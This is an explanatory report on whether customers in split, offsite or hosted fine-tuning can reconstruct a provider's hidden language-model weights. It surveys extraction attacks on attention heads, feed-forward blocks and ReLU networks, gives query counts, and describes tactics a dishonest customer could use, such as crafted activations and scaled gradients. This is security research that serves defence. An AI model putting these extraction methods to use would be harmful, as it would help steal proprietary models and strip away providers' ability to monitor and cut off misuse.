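# Recovering hidden model weights through split fine-tuning, emulators or adapter access

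## How can a model be fine-tuned without handing over its weights, and what would count as a leak?

Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts an existing AI model to a narrower job, such as answering questions about one company's contracts. Ordinarily the model and the training data have to be in the same place, which is a problem when one party (the provider) owns the model and another (the customer) owns the data. The provider usually regards the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, as valuable property, and the customer may be unwilling or legally unable to send its records elsewhere. There are several ways to get around this. The two parties can divide the model between them and pass intermediate results back and forth, the provider can send the customer a weakened stand-in to train with, or the customer can upload its data to a service that the provider runs. The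 customer doesn't receive the whole model in any of these arrangements, but that doesn't settle whether it can work out the missing part from what it does receive.

### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers *a*, multiplies it by a matrix of weights *A*, adds a list of biases *B* and applies a fixed non-linear function *g*. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives the output as *g(Aa + B)*. A common choice for *g* is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A layer's outputs are called its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same. Large language models use more elaborate layers, called transformer blocks, and a final layer that produces logits, which are one raw score for each token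 (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. For a language model, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a number in the network changed slightly. The computer computes gradients backwards, from the loss through the last layer to the first, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The computation for each layer requires only that layer's weights and activations and the gradient from the layer after it, so two parties can train one model without either seeing all of it.

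Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of GPU memory, so many customers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices. The model adds the product of each pair to one of its frozen weight matrices. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports training 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and using a third of the GPU memory. The trained matrices make up a LoRA adapter, a small file that is useless without the base model.

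### Split fine-tuning

*Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model together without pooling patient records. In the simplest design, the customer runs the first few layers on its own data and sends the provider the activations at the cut point, along with the labels (the right answers). The provider runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, and returns the gradient at the cut point so that the customer can update its layers.

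Sending labels defeats much of the purpose with language models. The label at each position is just the next token, so, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out, the labels contain the complete text. The U-shaped version avoids this: the customer holds the first and last layers and the provider holds the middle. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, illustrate it with the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 32 blocks, of which the customer holds two at each end and the provider the 28 between. One training step goes as follows:

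1. The customer runs a batch of text through the first two blocks and sends the activations to the provider.
2. The provider runs them through its 28 blocks and sends back what comes out.
3. The customer runs that through the last two blocks, obtains the logits and computes the loss.
4. The customer works the gradient back through the last two blocks and sends the provider the gradient at the second cut point.
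5. The provider works it back through the 28 blocks, updates whatever weights it is training there, and returns the gradient at the first cut point.
6. The customer updates its first two blocks.

At each training step, the customer sees the activations that enter and leave the hidden blocks, as well as the gradient that goes in at one end and the gradient that comes out at the other. The second gradient is the first multiplied by the transpose of the hidden blocks' Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each input at those activations. An honest customer gets all this just by training the model, but a dishonest one could also send activations that didn't come from real text, since nothing in the basic protocol prevents it. In the set-up of Qin and colleagues, access continues after training because the parties run the finished model together, with another round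 trip for every token it generates.

Some versions of split fine-tuning expose less of the model to the customer. In *A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023) leave only the bottom layers with the customer. The customer also keeps the labels, so the provider sends over the model's output and the customer sends back a gradient. If the customer's layers are frozen, the provider doesn't need to return a gradient at the cut point, and the customer can send all its activations at once.

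### Offsite tuning

*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) removes the round trips. The provider picks a few of the model's layers to train, typically at both ends, and compresses the frozen middle into an emulator, mainly by leaving layers out. It sends the trainable layers and the emulator to the customer, who runs every training step on its own machines. Text passes through the first trainable layers, the emulator and the last trainable layers. The customer then computes the loss, and the gradient flows back the same way, changing only the trainable layers. When training is finished, the customer returns those layers and the provider puts them back around the original middle layers.

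The emulator has to supply useful gradients but perform poorly enough that the customer still wants the real model. Xiao and colleagues tested this on OPT-1.3B, an open 1.3-billion-parameter model. On the WikiText benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning of the full model reached a perplexity of 12.52 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The tuned layers reached 15.54 with the emulator and 13.15 when returned to the full model. The gap was small on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the tuned layers scored 92.2% with the emulator and 92.9% in the full model. A customer who cared only about SciQ would have little reason to send the layers back.

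### Hosted fine-tuning

In a hosted service, the customer uploads a file of examples and chooses some settings, and the provider carries out every training step. OpenAI's *Jobs*, the reference page for its fine-tuning interface, says the customer can retrieve the names of the tuned model and its intermediate checkpoints, along with measurements such as training loss, validation loss and token accuracy, but no field contains weights. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar service, in which the customer can choose the adapter's size but gets back endpoints, which are addresses for querying the tuned model. AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod* describes a service that keeps checkpoints in storage it manages, and the customer can run evaluations or inference from them.

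Thinking Machines' *Tinker* gives the customer far more control. The customer writes the training loop, supplies a loss function, and calls the service to compute gradients, update the model or generate samples. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, and the customer can download their weights. The base models' weights are already public, but the same interface over a closed model would expose more than an upload form.

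OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never run fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

### What reaches the customer

The table covers the simplest two-part split, in which the provider computes the loss. The hosted base model is assumed to be closed unless noted otherwise.

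| | Split, two parts | Split, three parts | Offsite tuning | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real layers | The first few | The first and last few | The trainable layers | None |
| Activations | Those of its own layers | Those entering and leaving the hidden middle | Those of the trainable layers and emulator | None |
| Gradients | The one returned at the cut point | Those entering and leaving the hidden middle | Approximate ones, computed through the emulator | None from a closed service such as OpenAI's |
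| Outputs | None needed during training | Full logits | The emulator version's; the full model's only if the provider later serves it | Answers from the tuned model |
| Loss values | Only if the provider reports them | Computed by the customer for every batch | Computed by the customer, with the emulator in place | Summary figures from the provider |
| Finished adapters | Any on its own layers | Any on its own layers | The tuned layers, or adapters within them | A model name from OpenAI; a downloadable adapter from Tinker, on open base models |

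### Whose secret is at risk

Providers have commercial reasons to keep their weights private. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $4 million for training GPT-3, and Jagielski and colleagues observe that finding the right architecture and settings often costs more than the final training run. A copy also helps an attacker who doesn't plan to sell it, because it is easier to design an attack against a model whose weights are visible and then try it on the original.

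The other reason to keep the weights private is that the provider can then filter requests, watch for misuse and cut a customer off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, notes that developers cannot recall released weights, and that users can get past built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or jailbreaking (prompting a model so that it ignores its restrictions). A good enough stolen copy would raise the same problem, and the provider might not know it existed.

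The papers that propose these arrangements promise to protect the model. Xiao and colleagues argue that offsite tuning protects the owner's property because the full weights stay with the owner and the emulator performs much worse. Shen and colleagues aim to keep most parameters undisclosed to the customer. These claims describe what the provider sends and don't establish what a customer could infer. The attacks Shen and colleagues simulated targeted the customer's text.

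Much of the security research on split fine-tuning also focuses on a provider that tries to read the customer's data. Qin and colleagues built an attack that reconstructs private training text from activations and gradients. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a defence against a provider that knows all the current weights, including the customer's. These results have little bearing on weight theft by the customer. For instance, if a customer adds noise to its activations, the provider has more trouble reading the text, but the customer still knows exactly which noisy values it sent and what came back.

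### Grades of theft

Exact recovery here means obtaining the hidden parameters, except for differences that don't affect the model's behaviour. The strictest definition of theft would require a file identical to the provider's, but Jagielski and colleagues call this a strawman because for many networks no amount of querying could produce one. A functional copy has different weights but behaves like the hidden model, either on every possible input or only on some tasks.

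An imperfect copy can be judged by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the hidden model, or by its task accuracy, the share on which it is right. If the hidden model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a copy with perfect fidelity makes the same ten mistakes. A copy that answers all 100 correctly is more accurate, but its fidelity is only 90%. Accuracy is enough for someone who wants a free substitute for the product, but someone preparing an attack on the original needs fidelity.

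High fidelity is hard to reach by training a surrogate, the attacker's imitation of the hidden model. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all of the original training data and settings, yet the copy reached at most 93.4% fidelity because of randomness in both training runs. Perfect fidelity is also hard to verify. Jagielski and colleagues proved that testing whether two networks agree on every input is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, even with access to both sets of weights. Experimenters therefore usually measure agreement on a sample of inputs.

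The same paper describes networks that nobody can copy in full without an enormous number of queries. A network of width 3*k* can output zero everywhere except on a part of its input space so small that finding it takes on the order of *p^k* queries, where *p* is the number of values each input can take (256 for an ordinary image pixel). This is a worst case, and the proof assumes that the attacker sees only the inputs and outputs of the whole network. But a customer in split fine-tuning sees activations from inside the network, and often gradients.

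### Why the exact weights are out of reach

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show why a thief can never pin down the provider's actual file from behaviour alone. Let

*f(x)* = 3 · ReLU(2*x*) + 5 · ReLU(*x* − 1).

At *x* = 2, the first neuron contributes 12 and the second 5, for a total of 17. Reversing the order of the neurons changes the stored file but not the total. Tripling the first neuron's incoming weight and dividing its outgoing weight by three also changes only the file, because 1 · ReLU(6*x*) equals 3 · ReLU(2*x*) for every *x*. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs therefore cannot tell whether the provider stored the first neuron's weights as 2 and 3 or as 6 and 1.

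The ambiguity grows quickly with size. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that a hidden layer of *d* such neurons has *d*! equivalent orderings and *d* scaling factors that can take any positive value. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues further symmetries in transformers. In attention, the step by which a transformer relates one position in the text to another, the scores depend on the product of two weight matrices. Multiplying the first by any invertible matrix and adjusting the second to cancel it leaves the scores unchanged.

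The ambiguity among equivalent versions of the weights doesn't protect the provider, because they all compute the same function. A thief who finds any one of them has a working model to run or modify. Split fine-tuning also reduces the ambiguity, because the customer's own layers depend on the activations having a fixed order and scale at each cut point. A recovered middle section therefore has to match the provider's at both edges, and only its interior can differ.

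## Can hidden layers be solved for exactly from their inputs, outputs and gradients?

If the hidden section were a single linear layer, the customer could work out its weights in one or two training steps. Real hidden sections contain many non-linear layers, and exact recovery gets much harder as the number of layers grows. Researchers have recovered several components of a transformer one at a time, usually from small or isolated targets and with more numerical precision than a provider is likely to offer. Nobody in this line of work has yet recovered a whole stack of transformer blocks from the inputs, outputs and gradients at its two ends.

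### A single linear layer

Suppose the hidden section computes *y = Wx*, where *W* has two rows, (2, −1, 3) and (0, 4, 1). If the customer sends the activations (1, 0, 0), it gets back (2, 0), which is the first column of *W*. Sending (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) returns the other two columns, so three inputs reveal the whole matrix.

The backward pass recovers *W* in two queries. When the customer sends a gradient *g* in at the output side, the provider returns *Wᵀg*, the sum of the rows of *W* weighted by the entries of *g*. For *g* = (1, 0) this is 1 × (2, −1, 3) + 0 × (0, 4, 1) = (2, −1, 3), the first row. Sending (0, 1) returns the second. Two ordinary gradients from real training data would also work, provided that neither is a multiple of the other, because the customer knows what it sent and can solve for the rows.

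Solving for a linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs would take 4,096 vectors, whether activations from the forward pass or gradients from the backward pass. Split fine-tuning passes one vector per token, so two texts of 2,048 tokens each could supply them.

### Where a neuron switches on

Adding a layer of ReLU neurons makes the gradient depend on the input. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied this case because one popular way to explain a model's decision is to publish the gradient of its output with respect to its input. Their network has *d* inputs, *h* hidden neurons and one output:

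*f(x)* = Σ *wᵢ* · max(*Aᵢ* · *x*, 0)

Here *Aᵢ* is the list of incoming weights of neuron *i*, and *wᵢ* is its outgoing weight. Each neuron adds *wᵢAᵢ* to the gradient only while it is on. The gradient therefore stays constant until the input crosses a point where a neuron switches on or off, and there it jumps by that neuron's *wᵢAᵢ*.

The two-neuron network from the previous section, 3 · ReLU(2*x*) + 5 · ReLU(*x* − 1), shows this with a single input. Its slope is 0 for negative *x*, 6 between 0 and 1, and 11 beyond 1. The slope therefore jumps by 6 and then by 5, and each jump is the product of one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights (2 × 3 and 1 × 5).

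However, the attacker can't determine the signs from the jumps alone. If the first neuron were 3 · ReLU(−2*x*), which is on when *x* is negative, the slopes would be −6, 0 and 5, but the jumps would still be 6 and 5. With many inputs, the attacker likewise obtains either *wᵢAᵢ* or its negative, without knowing whether the neuron switched on or off. The slopes are enough to determine the signs in this tiny example, but in a larger network each gradient is a sum over an unknown set of active neurons. Milli and colleagues instead determine the signs from output values, by querying *h* suitable points and their mirror images. This gives 2*h* linear equations with a single solution.

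To find the jumps, the algorithm runs a binary search along a random line through the input space. If the gradients at two points differ, at least one neuron switches between them, so the algorithm checks the midpoint and keeps a half in which the gradient changes. Once the two points are close enough that only one neuron is likely to switch between them, it subtracts one gradient from the other. The number of queries grows roughly as *h* log *h* and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, *d*. An attacker who sees only outputs needs about *d* times as many queries, because estimating each gradient requires changing the inputs slightly, one at a time.

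A customer in three-part split fine-tuning has the access this algorithm requires. The customer can choose the activations that enter the hidden section and send back a gradient that picks out a single output, and the provider returns the gradient with respect to the input. This is an inference from the protocol, because Milli and colleagues were considering explanation services. Their proof covers only networks whose neurons have linearly independent incoming weights, which excludes any network with more hidden neurons than inputs. The feed-forward blocks of language models usually have more hidden neurons than inputs. Those of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, have 1,024 inputs and 3,072 hidden neurons.

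### Deeper networks

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended the idea to deeper ReLU networks and to attackers who see only outputs. They argued that extracting a model is a cryptanalysis problem, with the weights as the secret key. Their copies were 2²⁰ (about a million) times more precise than those of earlier attacks and required a hundredth as many queries. In their slides, they limit the result to small, fully connected ReLU networks with a few layers, 64-bit arithmetic, and fully precise inputs and outputs.

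The attack starts at the input and works upwards. An attacker who has the first layer can compute what the second layer receives and repeat the procedure there. At each layer, the attack recovers every neuron's weights up to an unknown multiple (the neuron's "signature"), then works out the sign. The sign step originally took time exponential in the size of the layer. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time and demonstrated it on a network with 1.2 million parameters. But *Navigating the Deep* (2025) points out that their success on deeper networks assumed the attacker already had the signatures, and that the method for recovering them didn't work in the deeper layers.

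According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), work presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2026 was the first to fully extract trained networks from their numerical outputs. The paper's own attack instead uses only the predicted label, such as "dog" or "cat". It assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any input, and that the network runs in high-precision arithmetic. The target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and were trained on small images of digits and clothing. The copies gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The new method for finding signs reuses data from the signature step and usually requires no further queries. On a larger network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons each, it got 506 of 510 signs right.

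These networks are tiny compared with language models, and extra access doesn't automatically help with bigger ones. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, gave their extraction code gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights. On their largest synthetic ReLU network, it still recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer in any of eight runs. With Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, it recovered between 51 and 57. On two image classifiers, the rebuilt models agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs. However, their procedure follows the label-only attack, which searches for points on the border between two labels, so a method designed around gradients might do better.

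Language models mostly use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which produce no jump. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended extraction to many of these in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, and concluded that neither smoothness nor keeping the activation function secret is an effective defence. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) covered several others in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, both with numerical outputs and with labels alone. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the common assumption that the architecture is known. All of this work concerns plain chains of layers, but a transformer also contains attention.

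### Attention

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved that an attacker who can choose the input vectors can recover a single attention head exactly. Their head takes a sequence of vectors, scores each one against the last using a matrix *W*, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the vectors' products with a second set of parameters, *v*. The attack has three steps:

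1. Send a sequence of one vector. All the attention falls on it, so the output is simply that vector's product with *v*. With *d* such queries, the attacker has all of *v*.
2. Send two vectors that differ by a chosen amount *u*. The attacker already knows *v*, so the only unknown in the output is how the attention divided between the two.
3. Convert the attention weight back into a difference of scores. This gives one linear equation in a column of *W*, and *d* equations determine the column.

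For example, suppose the second vector alone would give an output of 1, *u* would add 2 if the first vector received all the attention, and the actual output is 2.462. The first vector's attention weight is then 1.462 / 2 = 0.731, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.0. The whole procedure takes *d*² + *d* queries. In practice, *W* usually has far fewer free parameters than entries. A head might use only 128 dimensions in a model of width 4,096, for instance. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that the number of queries then scales with 128 × 4,096 (about 524,000) instead of 4,096² (about 16.8 million), up to a constant factor.

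In the last step, a small error in an attention weight can become a large error in the score difference. A weight of 0.999 means a difference of 6.9, while 0.9999 means 9.2. The proof avoids this by using probes small enough to keep the attention fairly even, but the tolerable error still shrinks as the model gets wider.

Real attention layers have several heads whose outputs add together. Two heads with the same *W* always attend to the same things, so an attacker can recover only their sum. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, recover everything else. They send one altered vector along with *m* identical ones. As *m* grows, the altered vector's share of the attention falls at a different rate in each head, and 2*H* values of *m* are enough to separate *H* heads. Further queries, built from sums of the earlier vectors, show which result belongs to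 which head. The method takes 4*Hd*² − 2*H* + 1 queries in total.

With outputs accurate to 180 digits, the method recovered every head in every run. Kim and Kim then rounded the outputs to ordinary 64-bit numbers and counted how often the method recovered the parameters to within 0.01. With heads of width 3, it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs for two heads, once for four heads, and never for eight. A split fine-tuning customer would get a whole vector for each position, whereas these attacks use one number. That might make recovery more robust, but neither paper tests it.

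### Feed-forward blocks

The other main part of a transformer block is its feed-forward network, which holds a large fraction of the parameters. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) uses the fact that smooth activations make the gradient change gradually as the input changes. Each hidden neuron contributes to this change, called curvature, only along the direction of its own incoming weights. The curvature of each output mixes the same set of directions in different proportions, so the attacker measures several of these mixtures and looks for one set of directions that explains them all.

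The attack was tested on small vision transformers whose feed-forward blocks have 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. It found the directions of the hidden neurons' weight vectors with an average alignment of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. It doesn't recover the vectors' lengths or signs, or the block's second layer, so those were fitted to another 12,000 input–output pairs. With the fitted block in place, the classifiers agreed with the originals on 93% of images for GELU and 95% for SiLU, so the result is a good functional copy of one block but not an exact recovery of its weights.

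Hasan and Vassilev note that this kind of access may arise in split inference, where separate parties run different parts of a model. They assumed that the attacker sees no gradients, so a fine-tuning customer who receives them might need fewer queries. Estimating curvature from outputs takes 2*d*² + 1 queries at each point for *d* inputs, or 8,193 for 64 inputs. A customer with gradients could instead nudge each input up and down and measure how the gradient changes. This would take 128 backward passes for each mixture, or 2,048 for the 16 mixtures that Hasan and Vassilev used. I inferred this saving from the mathematics, and no experiment has confirmed it.

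Most current language models use a gated version of the feed-forward block, which multiplies two sets of hidden values together. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attacked six such blocks from Qwen3-0.6B. The block computes

*y* = *Wₒ*(σ(*W_g x*) ⊙ *Wᵤx*),

where σ is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Curvature again gives the directions of the rows of *W_g*. The attacker then compares the outputs at *x* and −*x*. Half their difference doesn't depend on the signs of those rows, so it can fix the remaining sizes and weights first. Half their sum then gives linear equations for the signs.

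Shi and Fu ran the blocks in 64-bit arithmetic and recovered the weights for all 1,024 inputs but only 128 of the 1,024 outputs. The median error of the copy's outputs was below 0.001% in every layer. Between 84% and 97% of the entries in each recovered matrix were within one rounding step of the 16-bit values in the published model. They also recovered a block of Google's Gemma-3-1B across all of its inputs and outputs, with a median error of 0.49%.

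The attack becomes much less exact when the block itself runs in 16-bit arithmetic. On a smaller slice of the first Qwen layer, the median error rose to 4.6% and only 2.2% of the weights matched the stored values. An approximate copy like this might still be useful.

| | Target | What the attacker sees | Queries | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | One attention head of width *d* | One number per chosen sequence | *d*² + *d* | Exact, with a version for small errors | Proof of exact recovery |
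| Kim and Kim | Random attention layers, up to 8 heads of width 128 | One number per chosen sequence | Up to 524,273 | 180 digits | Error below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Hasan and Vassilev | Feed-forward block, 64 inputs | Full output vector | 8,193, plus 12,000 for fitting | Unrounded outputs | Directions 0.92–0.94 aligned |
| Shi and Fu | Qwen3-0.6B blocks, 1,024 inputs | 128 outputs | About 28.5 million for three of the layers | 64-bit | Median error below 0.001% |
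| Shi and Fu | First Qwen3-0.6B block, 192 inputs | 512 outputs | About 9.9 million | 16-bit | Median error 4.6% |

Shi and Fu estimate that their millions of queries would take between 27 hours and 33 days if the attacker sent them one at a time. But a training batch could carry thousands of queries at once, because a feed-forward block handles each token separately. At one query per token, 28.5 million queries would fit into about 13,900 texts of 2,048 tokens. The bigger problem for an attacker is that no customer can query a feed-forward block on its own.

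### Five obstacles, and what split fine-tuning does to them

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of several commercial models from their logits. They gave five reasons why the earlier attacks on ReLU networks don't scale to production language models:

1. The models accept tokens, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount and watch what happens.
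2. They use activation functions other than ReLU.
3. They contain components that the attacks couldn't handle, such as attention, layer normalization (which rescales each vector) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output).
4. They are orders of magnitude larger than any network that anyone had extracted.
5. They return outputs with limited precision.

Split fine-tuning removes the token obstacle for the hidden section, because the customer sends real-valued vectors at the cut point and can change any entry by as little as the number format allows. This follows from the protocol, but none of the papers above ran an extraction through a split fine-tuning session. The precision obstacle is probably weaker too, because the customer receives complete activation vectors and gradients, while an ordinary user receives text or a few probabilities. Those vectors may still have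 only 16 bits per number.

The 2026 research has largely solved the problem of unfamiliar activation functions, whatever the arrangement. Progress on the other components has been more uneven. A residual connection around a single feed-forward network is easy to handle, because the attacker knows the input and can subtract it. Layer normalization adds its own curvature, so Hasan and Vassilev insert their queries after it. A customer can't do that. In the LLaMA2-7B set-up described earlier, the customer's vectors pass through normalization and attention before they reach the first hidden feed-forward network, and the result passes through another 27 blocks before the customer sees anything. Shi and Fu describe dealing with the surrounding components as the main step left before anyone can attack a complete model. Split fine-tuning also doesn't reduce the difficulty that comes with size.

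### A floor of 1.7 million vectors

A simple count gives the least data that full recovery could require. Suppose the hidden section has 7 billion unknown weights and the provider returns vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each number can supply at most one equation, and solving for 7 billion unknowns takes at least 7 billion equations, so the customer needs at least

7,000,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 1.7 million vectors.

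At one vector per token, that is about 835 texts of 2,048 tokens. If the provider returns a gradient for each token as well as an activation vector, half as many texts are enough. An ordinary fine-tuning job could easily exceed this, so a provider can't count on the customer seeing too little data.

The count is approximate. It is based on each returned number carrying about as much information as a stored weight, which is reasonable if both have 16 bits. It also leaves out the many equivalent versions of the weights, which slightly reduce how much information the customer has to recover.

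More importantly, counting equations doesn't show how to solve them for the weights. For a linear layer, the equations are linear and a computer can solve them directly. For a deep network, each equation involves a huge number of weights multiplied together and passed through non-linear functions, and no known method solves 7 billion of those at once. Biswas and colleagues write that numerical outputs add constraints but don't turn the recovery of a deep network into ordinary linear regression. Many of the equations may also be redundant, because sending the same vector twice adds no information, and neither does sending one that doesn't activate the neurons in question.

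Known attacks differ widely in how close they come to the minimum number of queries. Kim and Kim's largest test recovered 132,096 parameters from 524,273 one-number answers, about four times the minimum, but each output had 180 digits. Shi and Fu recovered about 6.7 million weights from vectors of 128 numbers. The same count gives a minimum of 52,224 queries for their attack, which used roughly 545 times as many.

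### Depth, rounding and moving weights

The customer can't observe the layers of a deep hidden section separately. If the provider stacked two linear layers, *y* = *W₂W₁x*, the customer could learn only the product *W₂W₁*, however many vectors it sent. The product would be enough for a thief, because it computes the same output. But if there are non-linear functions between the layers, the product changes with the input. For a one-token text in a model of width 4,096, a customer could obtain the hidden section's complete Jacobian with 4,096 backward passes. The Jacobian describes how the section responds to small changes around that one input, so the customer would have to repeat the passes for an input further away.

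The attacks on deep ReLU networks deal with this by solving one layer at a time, but errors then accumulate. Biswas and colleagues derive a bound on the error in a neuron's recovered direction, and the bound grows with any error in the layers before it. The attacks may also miss some neurons, because a neuron can switch on without affecting the final output if every neuron it feeds into is off. The customer sees both ends of the hidden section and can start from either, but most of the layers are still in between.

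Rounding hurts most when an attack depends on small differences. The curvature methods change the input by a small step, combine several outputs that nearly cancel, and divide by the square of the step. Shi and Fu use a step of about 0.003 with 64-bit outputs. Rounding to the 16-bit format bfloat16 can change a number between 1 and 2 by up to 1/256, which becomes an error of more than 400 when divided by 0.003². A larger step reduces this error but averages the curvature over a wider range of inputs. When Shi and Fu rounded only the returned outputs to bfloat16, they had to raise the step to 5 and loosen their acceptance test, and the median error was 8%.

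However, coarse rounding isn't a dependable defence. Hasan and Vassilev found that rounding the outputs or adding random noise spoiled their attack at its original step size, but a better step size brought the average alignment back above 0.90. Gradients should also be less sensitive to rounding and noise, because estimating curvature from them requires dividing by the step size only once. Nobody has measured how much that would help with 16-bit gradients from a real split session.

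The attacks in the extraction papers all target a model whose weights stay fixed. During fine-tuning, the provider may update the hidden layers after every batch, so equations from different batches describe different weights. If the provider trains only LoRA adapters, the base weights stay fixed, but the customer still sees the combined effect of the base and a changing adapter. This problem doesn't arise if the provider freezes the hidden layers entirely.

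A dishonest customer could also try to keep the provider's weights nearly constant during training by sending very small gradients and scaling up the gradients it gets back, which are proportional to those it sends. Under plain gradient descent, the provider's updates would shrink in the same proportion. This would mostly fail with Adam, a common training method that rescales its updates. If the two parties keep running the finished model together, the customer could also wait until training ends and then send as many chosen vectors through the fixed weights as the provider allows, but it would no longer receive gradients.

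## How well have split-learning customers copied the provider's layers?

Customers in split training have made close copies of small image classifiers, but mainly when the provider hid only a few layers near the output. The copies became much worse as the provider hid more layers. One of the most successful methods relies on the layers the customer already holds rather than the provider's gradients. For language models, research on split fine-tuning has focused on what the provider can learn about the customer's data, and none of the surveys or benchmarks covered here tests theft by the customer.

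### A customer who gets no predictions

*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this kind of theft. In split federated learning, several customers train at once. Each runs its own copy of the first layers, and the system periodically averages the copies. Otherwise, training works as in the two-part split described earlier.

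The attacker is one of these customers. It knows the weights of its own layers, the architecture of the provider's layers and the loss function, but not the provider's weights. It never sees the model's predictions, either as logits or as labels. Li and colleagues first showed that older extraction attacks produced very accurate copies when the attacker could see predictions, which gives the provider a reason to withhold them. These attacks worked even when the provider hid many layers and the attacker used a different image dataset from the one the model was trained on.

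Without predictions, the customer can't use the previous section's exact method for ReLU networks, which needs output values to work out the signs. All five attacks in the study therefore aim for a functional copy. The customer keeps its own layers, attaches randomly initialized layers in place of the provider's, and trains the new ones. The attacks differ in where they get training examples and how they use the gradients.

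### Five ways to train a replacement

Craft-ME needs no real data. The customer starts with an image of random noise and picks a label, such as "cat". It runs the image through its own layers, sends the activations and the label to the provider, and gets a gradient back. It carries the gradient back through its own layers to the image and changes the pixels slightly to reduce the loss. After 20 or 50 rounds, the provider's layers classify the image as a cat. The customer does this many times for every label and trains the surrogate on the results.

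GAN-ME replaces this image-by-image work with a generator, a network that turns random numbers and a label into an image. The customer uses the provider's gradients to train the generator to produce images with a low loss for the chosen label, then trains the surrogate on those images.

GM-ME, where GM stands for gradient matching, uses real images from a similar dataset. The customer asks for the gradient of each image under several different labels, then trains the surrogate to produce the same gradients. For an image *x* and a label *y*, it minimizes

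*L*_GM = ‖∇ₓ *L*(*S*(*C*(*x*)), *y*) − ∇ₓ *L*(*V*(*C*(*x*)), *y*)‖²

where *C* is the customer's layers, *V* the provider's hidden layers, *S* the surrogate for them, and *L* the ordinary classification loss.

A hidden section with a single weight shows why several labels help. Suppose the provider multiplies an activation *a* by *v* = 3, and the loss is (*va* − *y*)². The gradient with respect to *a* is 2*v*(*va* − *y*), so for *a* = 1 and *y* = 1 the provider returns 12. A surrogate weight of 2 would give 4, and the matching loss would be (4 − 12)² = 64. Training can bring this loss to zero at the true weight, 3, or at −2, which also gives a gradient of 12. If the customer asks again with *y* = 0, the provider returns 18, which fits 3 or −3, so only 3 fits both gradients.

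The other two attacks require the customer to have some of the images used to train the provider's model. In Train-ME, the customer trains the surrogate layers on those images and their correct labels, without querying the provider. In SoftTrain-ME, the customer also requests the gradient for every possible label of each image. If the gradient for "dog" resembles the gradient for the correct label, "cat", the customer gives "dog" a larger share of a soft label, which might be mostly cat and slightly dog. The customer then trains the surrogate on both the correct labels and the soft ones.

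### Results on a small image classifier

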